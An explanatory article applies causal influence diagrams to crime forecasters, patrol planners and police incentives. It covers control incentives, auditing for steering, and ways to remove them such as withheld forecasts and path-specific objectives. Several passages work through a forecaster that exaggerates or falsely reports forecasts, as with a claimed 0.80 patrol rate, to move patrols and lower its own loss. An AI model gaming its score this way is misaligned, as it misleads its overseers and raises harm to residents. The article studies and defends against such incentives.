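A forecaster with a control incentive can lead to less crime than one without. When police have patrolled both cells in the past, scoring the forecaster on live accuracy leads to 0.80 expected crimes, compared with 1.15 when it is scored on accuracy on the log, because the live score depends on what happens when police leave cell 1.

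The harm this forecaster can do is also limited, whatever its objective. It affects crime only through patrols, which reduce crime in both cells, so it can raise crime only by misdirecting patrols or keeping them away. Expected crime therefore stays between 0.75, its level when police patrol both cells, and 1.20, its level when they patrol neither.

Whether this limit holds in a real city depends on two assumptions about the diagram's arrows. If patrols provoked crime in some places, the forecaster could also raise crime by directing police there. If offenders could read the map, a forecast could move crime to unflagged streets even when no officer acted on it.

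## Which added decision-makers would create a control incentive over crime?

In the diagrams so far, the forecaster is the only decision-maker. Police follow a fixed dispatch rule, officers record crimes at fixed rates, and offenders react to patrols in a fixed way. In a real city, people make choices at each of these points, and some of their careers depend on the crime figures. We can turn one fixed step at a time into a decision, give the new decision-maker a utility, and apply the path test to see whether that decision-maker has a control incentive over crime. The forecaster still has none, because developers still score it on the log.

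| Decision | Utility | Path through crime to the utility | Control incentive over crime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander chooses patrols | fewer recorded crimes | patrols → crime → records | yes |
| Officer chooses which reports to record | fewer recorded crimes this period | none | no |
| Software plans patrols | visits to past hot spots | none | no |
| Software plans patrols | fewer crimes in a simulator with deterrence | patrols → crime | yes |
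| Offender decides whether to commit a crime | gain from the crime, minus the risk of capture | offender's choice → crime | yes |

### A commander who chooses the patrols

Suppose a district commander reads the forecast and decides where to send patrols, and her superiors judge her by the number of recorded crimes. In the figure, $Q_1$ is the share of crimes that enter the log. The figure leaves out the lasting crime rate $N$.

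```
               +----> Q1 -----+
               |              v
L0 --> F1 --> [P1] --> C1 --> R1 --> <U>
```

The diagram has two paths from patrols to the commander's utility, one through crime and one through the share of crime recorded. It therefore admits a control incentive over crime and a separate one over the share recorded.

The two cells show how different these incentives can be. Like a forecaster rewarded for fewer recorded crimes, the commander does best to patrol cell 1 and not cell 2. The last two columns give the recorded rate if she keeps that choice but either crime or recording has the level that the opposite choice would have produced.

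| | Best choice | Recorded rate | With the other level of crime | With the other share recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | patrol | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Cell 2 | no patrol | 0.06 | 0.055 | 0.48 |

In cell 1, the patrol improves her figures only by deterring crime. In cell 2, she keeps officers away almost entirely because they would discover crime there. Her superiors would see a low total in both cases. Patrolling cell 2 as well would slightly reduce true crime but raise her recorded total from 0.24 to 0.62.

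The forecast helps the commander because it carries information about the lasting crime rate, so the diagram admits a response incentive on it. A forecaster with no incentive over crime can therefore affect it through a commander who has one.

A commander may also care only about crime in her own district. In *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime, Measurement, and Justice*, Adamson and Rentschler (2021) mention that officers they interviewed said they didn't have to reduce crime, only move it out of their jurisdiction. If patrols push a burglar into the next district, the commander's score improves, and the extra burglary in that district is a side effect.

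Mathematical models of patrol allocation often avoid this problem by counting crime everywhere. *Proactive Policing* (2026) minimises the total cost of crime over several locations when police can both deter and displace it. *Crime hotspot dynamics in residential burglary models with police response* (2026) compares several patrol strategies in a simulated city. The average crime level fell to about 0.92 when police were placed at every step to minimise expected crimes across the city. It was about 1.2 when they stayed where crime had first been concentrated, and hot spots survived in other places. The first strategy needs complete crime data in real time, which the paper calls operationally unrealistic. Police who responded to older data suppressed the current hot spot but arrived too late to stop a new one from forming elsewhere.

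### Rewards for cleared cases

Police forces also judge officers by the clearance rate, the share of crimes they count as solved. Adamson and Rentschler study how rewarding officers for a higher clearance rate affects crime. They use a principal-agent model, a game in which one party sets rewards and penalties for another who does the work.

Each civilian either earns an honest income or steals from someone else. An officer divides a fixed amount of effort between patrolling, which interrupts thefts, and investigating, which makes it more likely that the right person is punished. The officer gets a bonus $B$ for each interrupted theft that ends in a punishment, and expects a reprimand $R$ if the punished person is innocent.

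A civilian steals if their honest income is below

$$c = s - i\,(s + \psi \rho_C)$$

where $s$ is the value of the stolen goods, $i$ is the chance that the officer interrupts the theft, $\psi$ is the fine, and $\rho_C$ is the chance that the thief is the one who pays it after an interruption. Patrolling raises $i$ but leaves less effort for investigation, which lowers $\rho_C$. Deterrence needs both.

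One of the paper's numerical examples has 1,001 civilians with an average income of 3,000, a theft worth 10,000, a fine of 40,000 and 800 units of police effort. The percentages in the table follow from the model's formulas.

| Bonus divided by reprimand | Effort on patrol | Effort on investigation | Civilians who steal | Clearance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 700 | 90% | 6% |
| 1 | 400 | 400 | 41% | 26% |
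| 1.25 | 488 | 312 | 35% | 31% |
| 3 | 800 | 0 | 80% | 51% |

With no bonus, the officer investigates so carefully that no innocent person is punished, but hardly any thief meets a patrol. With a moderate bonus, the officer shifts effort to patrols, and theft falls. With a large bonus, the officer stops investigating and punishes someone more or less at random. A thief who meets a patrol then has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying the fine, so theft becomes attractive again.

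As the ratio rises from 1.25 to 3, the clearance rate increases from 31 to 51 percent while the share of thieves more than doubles. A force that looked only at clearances would conclude that its policing had improved. Adamson and Rentschler also prove that false punishments are already increasing at the point where crime is lowest. These results come from a simple game, so they show how a reward could backfire but don't measure how often it does.

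The officer and the civilians choose at the same time in this game. Civilians correctly expect a certain amount of patrolling but don't see the officer's actual choice, so there is no arrow from that choice to the number of thieves and no control incentive over theft. The officer does have value of control over theft and would gain from more of it, since every extra thief is another chance of a bonus. If offenders see patrols before they act, as in the pipeline, the diagram has an arrow from the officer's choice to the number of thieves, and an officer who earns a bonus per cleared case can lose money by deterring crime.

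### An officer who decides what to record

An officer can also improve the figures at a desk. Suppose residents report burglaries in cell 1 and an officer decides which reports to enter. Let $K_1$ be this decision. If her superiors judge her by this period's recorded crime, the only path to her utility is

$$K_1 \to R_1 \to U$$

The burglaries have already happened, so she can have a control incentive over the records but not over crime.

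Leaving out reports to make one month's figures look better can still affect later crime as a side effect. Without patrols, cell 1 has a recorded rate of 0.30, which is enough to bring a patrol in the next period. If the officer drops one report in five, the recorded rate falls to 0.24. A forecaster trained on these records forecasts 0.24, so no patrol comes, and the chance of a burglary stays at 0.60 instead of falling to 0.20.

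The result changes if her superiors add up the figures for two periods, because this path then reaches her utility:

$$K_1 \to R_1 \to L_1 \to F_2 \to P_2 \to C_2 \to R_2 \to U$$

If she drops a fifth of the reports in both periods, the total recorded rate is $0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48$. If she records everything in the first period, the forecast brings a patrol, and dropping a fifth of the reports in the second period gives $0.30 + 0.144 = 0.444$. She now gains from honest records in the first period because they lead to less crime in the second. The diagram admits a control incentive over later crime, and with these numbers the incentive is to reduce it.

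Crime counts can be manipulated, and police have manipulated clearances too. Adamson and Rentschler cite a case that the *Miami Herald* reported in 2018. In an internal inquiry ordered in 2014, an officer described an instruction to arrest black people with a criminal record who were walking through the area, so that police could pin unsolved burglaries on them. He said the purpose was to give the city a 100 percent clearance rate.

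Such false arrests don't change the number or location of recorded burglaries, so they wouldn't alter the map of a forecaster trained on burglary reports, though they would corrupt the log of one trained on arrests. They also leave the real burglars free, and a police chief who looked at clearances would have no reason to suspect this.

### Software that learns where to patrol

Some researchers have replaced the dispatch rule with software that learns to plan patrols by reinforcement learning. The program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. Unlike refitting a forecaster daily, this training compares the consequences of different actions, so it matters a great deal whether simulated patrols affect simulated crime.

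In *Cooperative Patrol Routing*, Palma-Borda, Guzmán and Belmonte (2025) trained a planner for three districts of Málaga, Spain. They divided the districts into cells of 50 by 50 metres and gave each cell a value based on about 304,000 crimes residents reported between 2010 and 2018. Teams of two, five or ten simulated patrols moved from cell to cell for one shift.

Finding a suitable reward took several attempts. When patrols earned the full value of a cell on every visit, they all went to one high-crime cell and stayed there. When the value fell with each visit, they all stayed in one high-crime area. The final reward adds a bonus for the first visit to a cell and penalises patrols for leaving the district or passing through cells of little value. Each patrol receives the team's total reward, plus its own reward a second time to discourage it from leaving the work to others.

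The resulting routes covered more than 90 percent of the cells in the top 3 percent for crime, and 65 percent of those in the top 20 percent. These figures measure how well patrols reach places where people reported crime in the past. They don't measure how much crime the patrols would prevent, because the crime values never change during training. The planner's reward depends on patrols and on past crime, but no path runs from patrols through crime to the reward. Like a forecaster scored on the log, the planner therefore has no control incentive over crime, although its routes could reduce crime in Málaga if police used them.

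*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Joint Police Patrol and Dispatch* (2024) trains software to position patrols and send them to incidents. The software's reward is higher when response times are short and when fewer incidents drop out of a full queue. If patrols deterred incidents in the simulator, there would be fewer incidents to respond to, so a path would run from patrols through incidents to response times. The software could then increase its reward by preventing crime, even though the reward doesn't include crime reduction.

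Other simulators include deterrence. In *A Digital Shadow for Modeling, Studying and Preventing Urban Crime* (2025), a simulated offender is less likely to act in a cell where police are present or have often been during the past month. This influence fades if the patrols leave. *Police Patrol Optimization with Geospatial Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a slide presentation by the mapping company Esri, describes a learning environment that simulates crime from past data and also models deterrence. If someone trains a planner in an environment like this and rewards it for fewer crimes, the path is complete:

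$$P_1 \to C_1 \to U$$

The planner then has a control incentive over simulated crime. Its effect on real crime depends on whether the simulator models deterrence accurately. For example, if simulated patrols deterred drug dealing as strongly as burglary, the planner would send too many officers to places like cell 2.

### A forecaster that feeds the planner

*Spatiotemporal Risk-Aware Patrol Planning Using Value-Based Policy Optimization and Sensor-Integrated Graph Navigation* (Majumdar, Awasthi and Szolga, 2025) describes a system in which a neural network predicts the crime risk in each neighbourhood and a planner uses these predictions to route an autonomous patrol vehicle. The predictions are part of both the planner's observations and its reward, which penalises it for missing predicted hot spots. The paper gives contradictory results on which learning algorithm earned more reward, so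 the system's design is more informative than its scores.

Testing each part of a combined system separately can miss how the parts behave together. Everitt and colleagues explain this with the actor-critic method, a common form of reinforcement learning. The actor chooses actions and is trained to get high scores from the critic, which is trained to predict the reward that will follow each action. The action changes the state of the world, which changes the reward. But the actor's utility is the critic's score, and no path runs from the action through the state to that score, so the actor has no control incentive over the state. It still acts as if it had one, because the critic has learned which actions lead to high rewards.

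The same thing can happen with a forecaster and a patrol planner. Suppose the forecaster predicts two recorded rates for each cell, one with a patrol and one without. Developers train it on a log that includes periods with and without patrols, so it learns rates of 0.18 with a patrol and 0.30 without for cell 1, and 0.44 with a patrol and 0.06 without for cell 2. The planner picks the patrols with the lowest total forecast, so it patrols cell 1 and avoids cell 2, just like the commander.

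Neither the forecaster nor the planner has a control incentive over crime. The forecaster's score depends on old records, and the planner's score is a forecast that it reads before any patrol goes out. Together, though, they choose patrols for their effect on recorded crime. Suppose patrols in cell 1 stopped deterring burglars but officers still recorded 90 percent of burglaries. The recorded rate with a patrol would rise to 0.54, the retrained forecaster would learn this, and the planner would withdraw the patrol. The system therefore adapts to the effect of patrols on crime, even though neither part's own diagram has a path through crime.

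This depends on the forecaster comparing what happens with and without a patrol. PredPol's formula doesn't make this comparison, and the forecaster that Majumdar and colleagues describe gives only a single risk for each neighbourhood. A planner that sends officers to the highest-risk places therefore gets no information about what the officers will achieve. Adding patrol data can make forecasts more accurate and fairer, but it could also turn the forecaster into the critic in an actor-critic system, with the planner as the actor.

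As with Carey's Q-learning program, the result depends on how the analyst draws the diagram, in this case with one decision-maker or two.

### Offenders who anticipate the police

Offenders are decision-makers too, and they have a control incentive over their own crimes. If they can read the forecast, it has value of information for them because they can use it to work out where patrols will be. The forecast can then affect crime directly, but a forecaster scored on the log gains nothing from this.

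Ichihashi (2023), in *Privacy, Transparency, and Policing*, asks how much police should know when offenders anticipate what they will do with the information. The model is mainly about individuals, but Ichihashi points out that it also describes forecasts of places. Each place offers a return to crime $x$ between 0 and 1. Police can search only a limited share of places, and a person they catch loses $L$, which is more than 1. If police search a place with probability $\sigma$, a crime there is worth

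$$x - \sigma L$$

The police want to prevent crimes and catch offenders, but they put prevention first. They choose where to search at the same time as offenders decide whether to act.

Suppose returns are spread evenly between 0 and 1, $L$ is 2 and police can search one place in eight. If they know nothing about the places, they search each with probability 1/8, so an offender expects to lose 0.25. An offender therefore expects to gain from crime wherever the return is above 0.25, which is in 75 percent of places.

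Giving the police secret information about the places raises crime to 100 percent. Suppose offenders avoided some low-return places because they expected searches there. Police who knew that these places were quiet could secretly move the searches to places with crime and catch more people. Offenders anticipate this, so they stop avoiding the quiet places. In every equilibrium (a state in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour), crime happens almost everywhere.

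Police can do better if their information is deliberately incomplete and offenders know what information the police have. In the example, the best information is a score between 0 and 0.5 for each place. A place with a return below 0.5 gets its true return as its score, while a place with a higher return gets a random score from the same range. When police see a score of 0.3, the place is equally likely to have a return of exactly 0.3 or one above 0.5. They search it with probability 0.15, so an offender's expected loss is 0.3, just enough to deter a crime if the return is 0.3. The police can't move this search to a more crime-prone place because they can't tell which places those are. Crime falls to 50 percent, the lowest rate possible here with any information.

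Ichihashi calls this signal an antithesis of predictive policing, which is meant to identify the places that the signal hides. The model also implies that police with fewer officers should collect less information, but police chiefs often buy forecasting software to make up for tight budgets.

The result is extreme because the model assumes that police can freely learn anything and that offenders correctly anticipate the search strategy. Real burglars probably know much less. Ichihashi concedes that the ideal signal may be too complicated to use. The model also fits visible patrols poorly, since a burglar who sees a police car can react to the car itself.

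For incentive analysis, the useful part is what publication does to the arrows. With secret information, nothing the police choose can reach the offenders before they act. The police want less crime, but no path runs from their decisions through crime to their utility, so they have no control incentive over it. Publishing the information adds this path:

$$\text{information} \to \text{offenders' choices} \to C_1 \to U$$

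The police can then gain by choosing their information for its effect on crime.

### Why several decision-makers complicate the tests

The single-decision tests treat everything outside the decision as a fixed mechanism. With several decision-makers, other people may change their behaviour in response to the change being tested. A lone decision-maker can ignore an observation, so observing more can't lower the best utility they can achieve. But in Ichihashi's model, police who can gather information in secret are worse off than if they knew nothing, because offenders change what they do.

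Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to keep using the tests. One is to give every decision-maker but one a fixed policy, as the forecaster's diagram does with dispatch. This is reasonable if police keep the same dispatch rule for months.

If a commander can adjust the patrol threshold, an analyst who treats it as fixed can get the wrong result. When developers score the forecaster live, its best forecast for cell 1 is 0.25, which is too high but brings a patrol. Suppose the commander notices the exaggeration and raises the threshold to 0.45. A forecast high enough to bring a patrol would then have an expected loss of 0.2205, compared with 0.2100 for a forecast of 0.30 and no patrol. The forecaster would do better to forecast 0.30, and without a patrol the chance of a crime would rise from 0.20 to 0.60.

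The alternative is to treat several decisions as one, made by a single decision-maker who chooses a rule for each. This works for the forecaster and planner if their shared utility is fewer recorded crimes. A path then runs from patrols through crime to the utility, so the test detects the control incentive that it missed when each part had its own diagram. But the test no longer shows whether the incentive belongs to the forecaster or the planner, which someone would need to know to decide which part to change. This approach also can't combine people with different aims, such as a commander and a burglar.

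According to *Discovering Agents*, the single-decision test is valid when no other mechanism adapts to the change in question. The forecaster and planner fail this condition if the forecaster retrains after patrols lose their effect on crime, but meet it if developers freeze the forecaster, because the planner would then keep patrolling cell 1 even though the patrols no longer deterred anyone.

Everitt and colleagues also report a complete graphical test for value of information when one decision-maker makes several decisions and remembers enough of what it knew earlier. They leave general definitions and tests for several decision-makers to future research.

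## How could such an incentive be detected and removed?

One way to test whether a forecaster steers crime is to change how its forecasts affect the world, retrain it and see how it adapts. This test applies the definition in *Discovering Agents*, where an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions influenced the world differently.

In the paper's example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is usually on the right, and ice under the mouse makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. If someone usually puts the cheese on the left and the mouse learns this, it starts going left. A rock that happens to block a pipe doesn't adapt when the pipe gets wider, so the rock isn't an agent.

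The change has to last long enough for the system to learn about it, and the test has to include the process that created the system. A thermostat won't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. A forecaster with frozen parameters won't adapt either. An auditor therefore has to rerun both the daily refit and any outer selection, such as a vendor's yearly choice between models. Rerunning only the refit would miss an incentive that comes from that choice.

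### Following the data or steering it

Adaptation alone is weak evidence that a crime forecaster has an incentive to influence crime, because anything that changes the records also changes a forecaster trained on them. Suppose police patrol cell 1 and each refit uses only the latest records. The recorded rate is 0.18, so the next forecast is 0.18. If patrols stopped deterring burglars but officers still recorded 90 percent of burglaries, the recorded rate would be 0.54. The next forecast would triple to match it, even though refitting takes no account of the forecast's effects.

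*Discovering Agents* separates the two kinds of adaptation by cutting the effects of the system's output. If the system still adapts in the same way when its output affects nothing, its reason for adapting can't be an effect of that output. The full procedure would also cut the forecast's effect on its own score, leaving the forecaster with nothing to optimise, so for the pipeline it makes more sense to cut only the arrow from forecast to patrols.

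An auditor could do this with two copies of the same simulated city. In the first, patrols follow the forecasts. In the second, they follow the first city's patrol schedule, regardless of the second city's forecasts. The two cities' records then differ only by chance. The table shows the forecasts for cell 1.

| How people train or choose the forecaster | Do patrols deter? | Forecast when patrols follow it | Forecast when patrols are copied |
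|---|---|---|---|
| Refit on records from a patrolled round | yes | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Refit on records from a patrolled round | no | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Selection by live accuracy | yes | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Selection by live accuracy | no | 0.24 | 0.30 |

The refitted forecaster changes a lot, but by the same amount in both cities, so this change only reflects the data. The selected forecaster changes by just 0.01 in the first city, but its forecasts differ between the cities, which is evidence of steering. They are 0.07 too high when a patrol would lower the recorded rate and 0.06 too low when a patrol would raise it.

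Police in a real city can easily change the dispatch threshold, whereas nobody can switch off deterrence. If they raised the threshold gradually from 0.25, the best live forecast for cell 1 would rise with it until the threshold reached 0.42. The forecast would then drop to 0.30, because exaggerating enough to attract a patrol would no longer be worthwhile. But a forecaster with no incentive to influence crime can also follow the threshold, as the average of all past records does in cell 1. So forecasts that cluster around the threshold are a reason to investigate, but they don't prove steering.

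The test can also miss an incentive. The best live forecast for cell 2 is 0.06 whenever the threshold is above 0.06, so raising the threshold doesn't change the forecast. Only a threshold of 0.06 or less would reveal that the forecaster gains by keeping police away. At 0.05, for example, its best forecast would fall to 0.04. Retraining also involves randomness, so an auditor would have to retrain the system several times to learn how much forecasts vary by chance.

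#### A problem for the path tests

*Discovering Agents* also raises an objection to reading incentives from a diagram, using the proposal to reward a recommender for clicks predicted by a separate user model. If developers trained that model on users' reactions to past recommendations, a change in those reactions would change the predictions, and so the recommendations. The recommender would adapt to its influence on users, although its diagram has no path through their changed opinions.

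A retrained crime forecaster raises a similar doubt, because a change in how crime responds to patrols also changes the records used to score later forecasts. For ordinary refitting, the comparison with copied patrols shows that the forecaster adapts to this change without steering crime. If a planner acts on the forecasts, an auditor would have to test the planner and forecaster together.

### Why records can't settle the question

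Different causal structures can produce the same records. In cell 1, the recorded rate falls from 0.30 to 0.18 when police arrive because patrols deter most burglars. It would fall by the same amount if patrols deterred nobody but made residents less willing to call the police, so that the share of burglaries recorded dropped from 50 to 30 percent. The best live forecast is 0.25 in both cases, but the forecaster has a control incentive over crime in the first and only over recording in the second. An auditor would need a victim survey or another independent measure of crime to tell the two cases apart.

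*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) proves a related result about people who adapt to a scoring rule. In its example, a company favours job applicants who contribute to open-source software. This rule encourages applicants to improve if contributing makes people better engineers, but only encourages them to game the rule if good engineers simply tend to contribute more.

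Miller and colleagues show that a procedure that could always find a rule that encourages improvement, whenever one exists, could also reveal the direction of every arrow in a causal graph. To test the arrow between two connected variables, we assume that people can change only the first and ask the procedure for a rule that improves the second. If it finds one, the arrow points from the first to the second, and if it reports that none exists, the arrow points the other way. The proof assumes that some change to a cause can always improve its effect. Observational data generally can't determine the direction of the arrows, so no such procedure can rely on it alone.

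The theorem is about the people being scored, so it applies to a forecaster only by analogy. A police force that wants a live score to reward lower crime has to know how patrols affect both crime and how much of it is recorded. The force can learn this from experiments, but not from a log of recorded crime alone.

#### What an auditor needs

An auditor of a crime forecaster would need at least the following:

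- The loss function and the dates of the records that go into it, which show whether developers score the forecast live.
- The selection rule, meaning who keeps, tunes or replaces forecasters and which results they use. This should include the rejected candidates and their scores.
- The patrol logs and the dispatch rule, which show whether a forecast changed where officers went.

The first two can be enough to rule out a control incentive without an experiment, if they show that the path is missing. If the path exists, the auditor needs patrol logs to estimate how much a forecaster could gain by using it. These logs may be hard to get, as The Markup found.

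Checking the software's list of inputs is not a reliable way to detect such an incentive. Miller and colleagues describe a rule that uses only a symptom of the quality it is meant to encourage, yet still leads people to improve that quality, because changing the cause and the symptom together is easier for them. Likewise, a forecasting system that receives no patrol data can still have an incentive to influence crime through patrols.

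### Scoring only withheld forecasts

The simplest way to remove the incentive is to train and select forecasters only on the log. This removes the arrow from new records to the score, but the score then can't measure how well a forecaster works once police act on its forecasts. Other methods let developers use new records with less risk of rewarding a forecaster for changing them.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose one for an AI system that only answers questions. Their concern is that a very capable system could gain more reward by manipulating the people who read its answers. In their design, a random draw occasionally hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic process later scores it against what happened. The system gets no reward for answers that people read. For a crime forecaster, the utility would be

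$$U = -I_E\,(F_1 - R_1)^2$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if the forecast is withheld and 0 otherwise. The best forecast is then $\mathbb{E}[R_1 \mid E]$, the recorded rate expected when nobody sees the forecast.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this design with two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. The score depends only on the second copy, so no path runs from the answer through the real world to the score. In the crime-forecasting pipeline, withholding the forecast removes the arrow from forecast to patrols in every scored round.

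If police don't patrol the two cells on withheld days, the best forecasts are 0.30 for cell 1 and 0.06 for cell 2. Police then patrol cell 1, and they keep patrolling it even after years of patrols have lowered its recorded rate on ordinary days to 0.18. A forecaster trained on the whole log could instead lead them to stop patrolling cell 1.

#### What it costs

The forecaster learns only from withheld days. If police withhold one forecast in twenty, a year provides about 18 days of data for each cell. The estimated rate for cell 1 would have a standard error of about 0.11, far too large to distinguish 0.30 from the threshold of 0.25. Each withheld day would also raise expected burglaries in cell 1 by 0.40, or about seven over the year.

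The forecasts can also stay wrong on days when people use them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. When investors saw a forecast, the company's profit was 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 percent of the forecast. For example, a company that would have earned 6 and was forecast to earn 6 instead earned 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for forecasts withheld from investors but not for those they saw. Similarly, a forecast of 0.30 for cell 1 is 0.12 too high whenever it brings a patrol. Police can still use it as an estimate of what would happen without a patrol, as long as they know that is what it means.

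#### When it fails

Officers can still follow a withheld forecast if it resembles earlier ones. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, the map changed so little from day to day that officers could have gone to nearly all the places on a new map without seeing it. If a vendor selects models by their results on days when maps are withheld, each model can still affect those results through the maps it issued earlier. Withholding maps for several weeks would help, but it would leave streets unprotected for longer.

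If police withhold the forecast for one box but use the forecasts for the boxes around it, nearby patrols may still change crime in the withheld box. A forecaster that chooses the whole map could then influence its score through those patrols. Field studies found little sign of crime moving into nearby streets, but withholding forecasts for a whole district at a time would be safer.

The result also depends on what police do when the forecast is withheld. Suppose they follow an analyst's map on those days, as in Los Angeles, and the analyst always sends them to cell 1. Those days would then show a rate of 0.18, and a forecast of 0.18 would end the patrols on the other days. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second system the same question after withholding the first system's answer. The first system's best answer would then allow for people acting on the second system's answer,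 so it would no longer describe a world without forecasts.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version in which withholding happens only in the system's planning model, so no street has to go without a patrol to produce the score. However, the forecasts then depend on how accurately the model represents a city without them, and a police force that has always patrolled cell 1 may have no data to check this.

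### Separate forecasts with and without a patrol

Instead of one number, the forecaster can give two for each cell, one for each patrol condition:

| | If police patrol | If police don't patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Cell 2 | 0.44 | 0.06 |

These forecasts are correct whichever condition police choose, although no single forecast for cell 1 was self-consistent. Boeken and colleagues prove that, when we know only the causal graph, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when the condition blocks every route from the forecast to the outcome. The pipeline meets this requirement because, once we know whether police patrolled, changing the forecast no longer changes the recorded rate.

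Mishler and Dalmasso make a similar recommendation for risk assessments used by courts, doctors and lenders. A model that helps judges decide whether to detain defendants, for example, should predict whether a defendant would reoffend if released. Its target then stays the same when judges change how often they detain people, so developers don't have to retrain it after each such change.

The drawback is that developers need data from comparable days with and without patrols. If officers visit cell 1 only on quiet nights when they have time, the crime rate with a patrol will look too low. Randomly assigning patrols would solve this. Recording everything that affects both patrols and crime would too, but is probably unrealistic.

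#### Misreporting the condition that doesn't happen

If developers score these forecasts live, the forecaster can still gain by influencing which condition occurs. In the nightlife area, the recorded rate is 0.45 with a patrol and 0.72 without one. Suppose police go there only if the forecast with a patrol is lower than the one without. Correct forecasts bring a patrol and have an expected loss of 0.2475. If the forecaster instead claims that the rate with a patrol would be 0.80, police stay away and the expected loss falls to 0.2016. The chance of a crime rises from 0.50 to 0.80, and because no patrol takes place, nobody finds out that the claim was false.

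Giving two forecasts therefore makes a correct forecast possible but doesn't by itself cut the path from the forecast through patrols and crime to the score. Boeken and colleagues discuss several repairs. One requires police to make the final decision partly at random and divides each loss by the probability of the condition that occurred. If a forecast brings a patrol with probability $\pi$, and $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$ are the expected losses with and without one, the expected weighted loss is

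$$\pi\,\frac{\ell_1}{\pi} + (1-\pi)\,\frac{\ell_0}{1-\pi} = \ell_1 + \ell_0$$

The probability cancels out, so the forecaster can't gain by influencing where police go. In the nightlife area, the correct forecasts have a total loss of 0.4491, and the false claim raises it to 0.5716. For this to work, police must sometimes act against their own judgement and must know how likely they were to do so. If they depart from the rule one time in ten, each of those results counts ten times, so the score varies widely by chance.

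Another repair compares the forecast with the observed rate over many rounds and subtracts the part of the gap that chance would explain. For one condition with $n$ observations, forecast $f$ and observed rate $\hat p$, the estimated error is

$$(\hat p - f)^2 - \frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n-1}$$

Unlike squared error on individual outcomes, this measure gives no advantage to conditions that are easier to predict. But it doesn't penalise a false forecast for a condition that never occurs, so some random patrols would still be useful.

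A third option is to keep an incentive but direct it toward good outcomes. Boeken and colleagues show that rewarding a forecaster mainly for the quality of the outcome, with a sufficiently small bonus for accuracy, can make its best strategy to lead the decision-maker to the best action and forecast the result correctly. This deliberately creates a control incentive, so a police force would need a good measure of true crime, not just recorded crime.

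Conditional forecasts fail if the forecast affects crime in some way that the condition leaves out. This happens if burglars read the map, or if patrols in neighbouring boxes affect crime in this one. Mishler and Dalmasso explicitly assume that one person's outcome doesn't depend on how others are treated. Allowing for patrols in a box and its eight neighbours would require $2^9 = 512$ forecasts for every box, most of them for combinations of patrols that police have rarely or never tried.

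### Taking crime out of the score

Farquhar and colleagues propose removing the incentive by changing the objective. They call a part of the world "delicate" if what people want for it is hard to specify and deliberately influencing it can easily cause harm. A path-specific objective rewards an action only for the effects that don't pass through the delicate part.

In one of their examples, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary optimal agent pushes the person into the river. A path-specific objective scores the agent as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long way round. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent can still take the short path.

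The calculation uses the same nested counterfactual as the definition of a control incentive. If crime is the delicate variable, the forecaster's objective is

$$U_{C_{\bar f}}$$

The modified score is calculated with the actual forecast and the patrols it leads to, but with crime at the level that a default forecast $\bar f$ would have produced. The forecast therefore can't affect the score by changing crime.

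In the two-cell example, cutting only this path makes things worse, because it removes the forecaster's control incentive over crime but leaves the one over recording. Suppose the default is no patrol, so the score uses 0.60 as the chance of a crime in cell 1 whatever the forecaster does. A patrol can then affect the score only through recording, which would raise the rate from 0.30 to 0.54 and make the records harder to predict. The best forecast is therefore 0.24, which keeps police away.

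Developers can avoid this by treating the records as delicate too. The score then uses the records that the default patrols would have produced, and the choice of default decides the outcome:

| What the score holds fixed | Forecasts for cells 1 and 2 | Where patrols go | Expected true crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (live accuracy) | 0.25 and 0.06 | cell 1 | 0.80 |
| Crime, as if neither cell had a patrol | 0.24 and 0.06 | neither cell | 1.20 |
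| Records, as if neither cell had a patrol | 0.30 and 0.06 | cell 1 | 0.80 |
| Records, as if both cells had a patrol | 0.18 and 0.44 | cell 2 | 1.15 |

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set the default. Developers can simulate what would happen under a policy they trust, predict how the delicate variable usually changes, or keep it at its initial value. The default must not depend on the action being scored, because that would restore the causal path. For example, if someone is choosing between forecasters by their results over a year, last month's crime under the same forecaster would be a poor default because it depends on which forecaster they chose.

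Path-specific objectives can require little extra computation. In Farquhar and colleagues' recommender simulation, these objectives added less than 15 percent to training time and didn't meaningfully reduce accuracy. The causal knowledge is harder to get. Developers need a causal graph and at least a partial measurement of the delicate variable, but police can't observe most unreported crime. Farquhar and colleagues also note that experiments alone can't generally identify these effects beyond a single time step. Spillover between areas adds more arrows that developers have to cut, and missing one can leave the incentive in place.

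### What remains after removal

All these methods change only how people score or train the forecaster, so its forecasts still have side effects on crime when police act on them. Removing the incentive also removes any reward that the live score happened to give the forecaster for reducing crime.

The records also stay biased, so even a correct forecast of recorded crime can badly understate true crime in places like cell 2. Withholding the forecast or asking for one under each condition doesn't reveal drug dealing that nobody reports. The correction by Ensign and colleagues can reduce the bias from discovered offences, but it can't recover offences that residents don't report and officers don't discover.

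The people involved still have their own incentives and can undo the repair. A commander whose superiors judge her by recorded crime could use correct conditional forecasts to keep officers out of cell 2. On days when the forecast is withheld, officers who expect a burglary may reasonably go to the street anyway, and the forecast's score would then depend on what they remember from earlier maps. And if a vendor trains its forecaster only on data from those days, but the police force renews the contract based on a high live hit rate, the vendor can still gain by choosing a model that changes the records.
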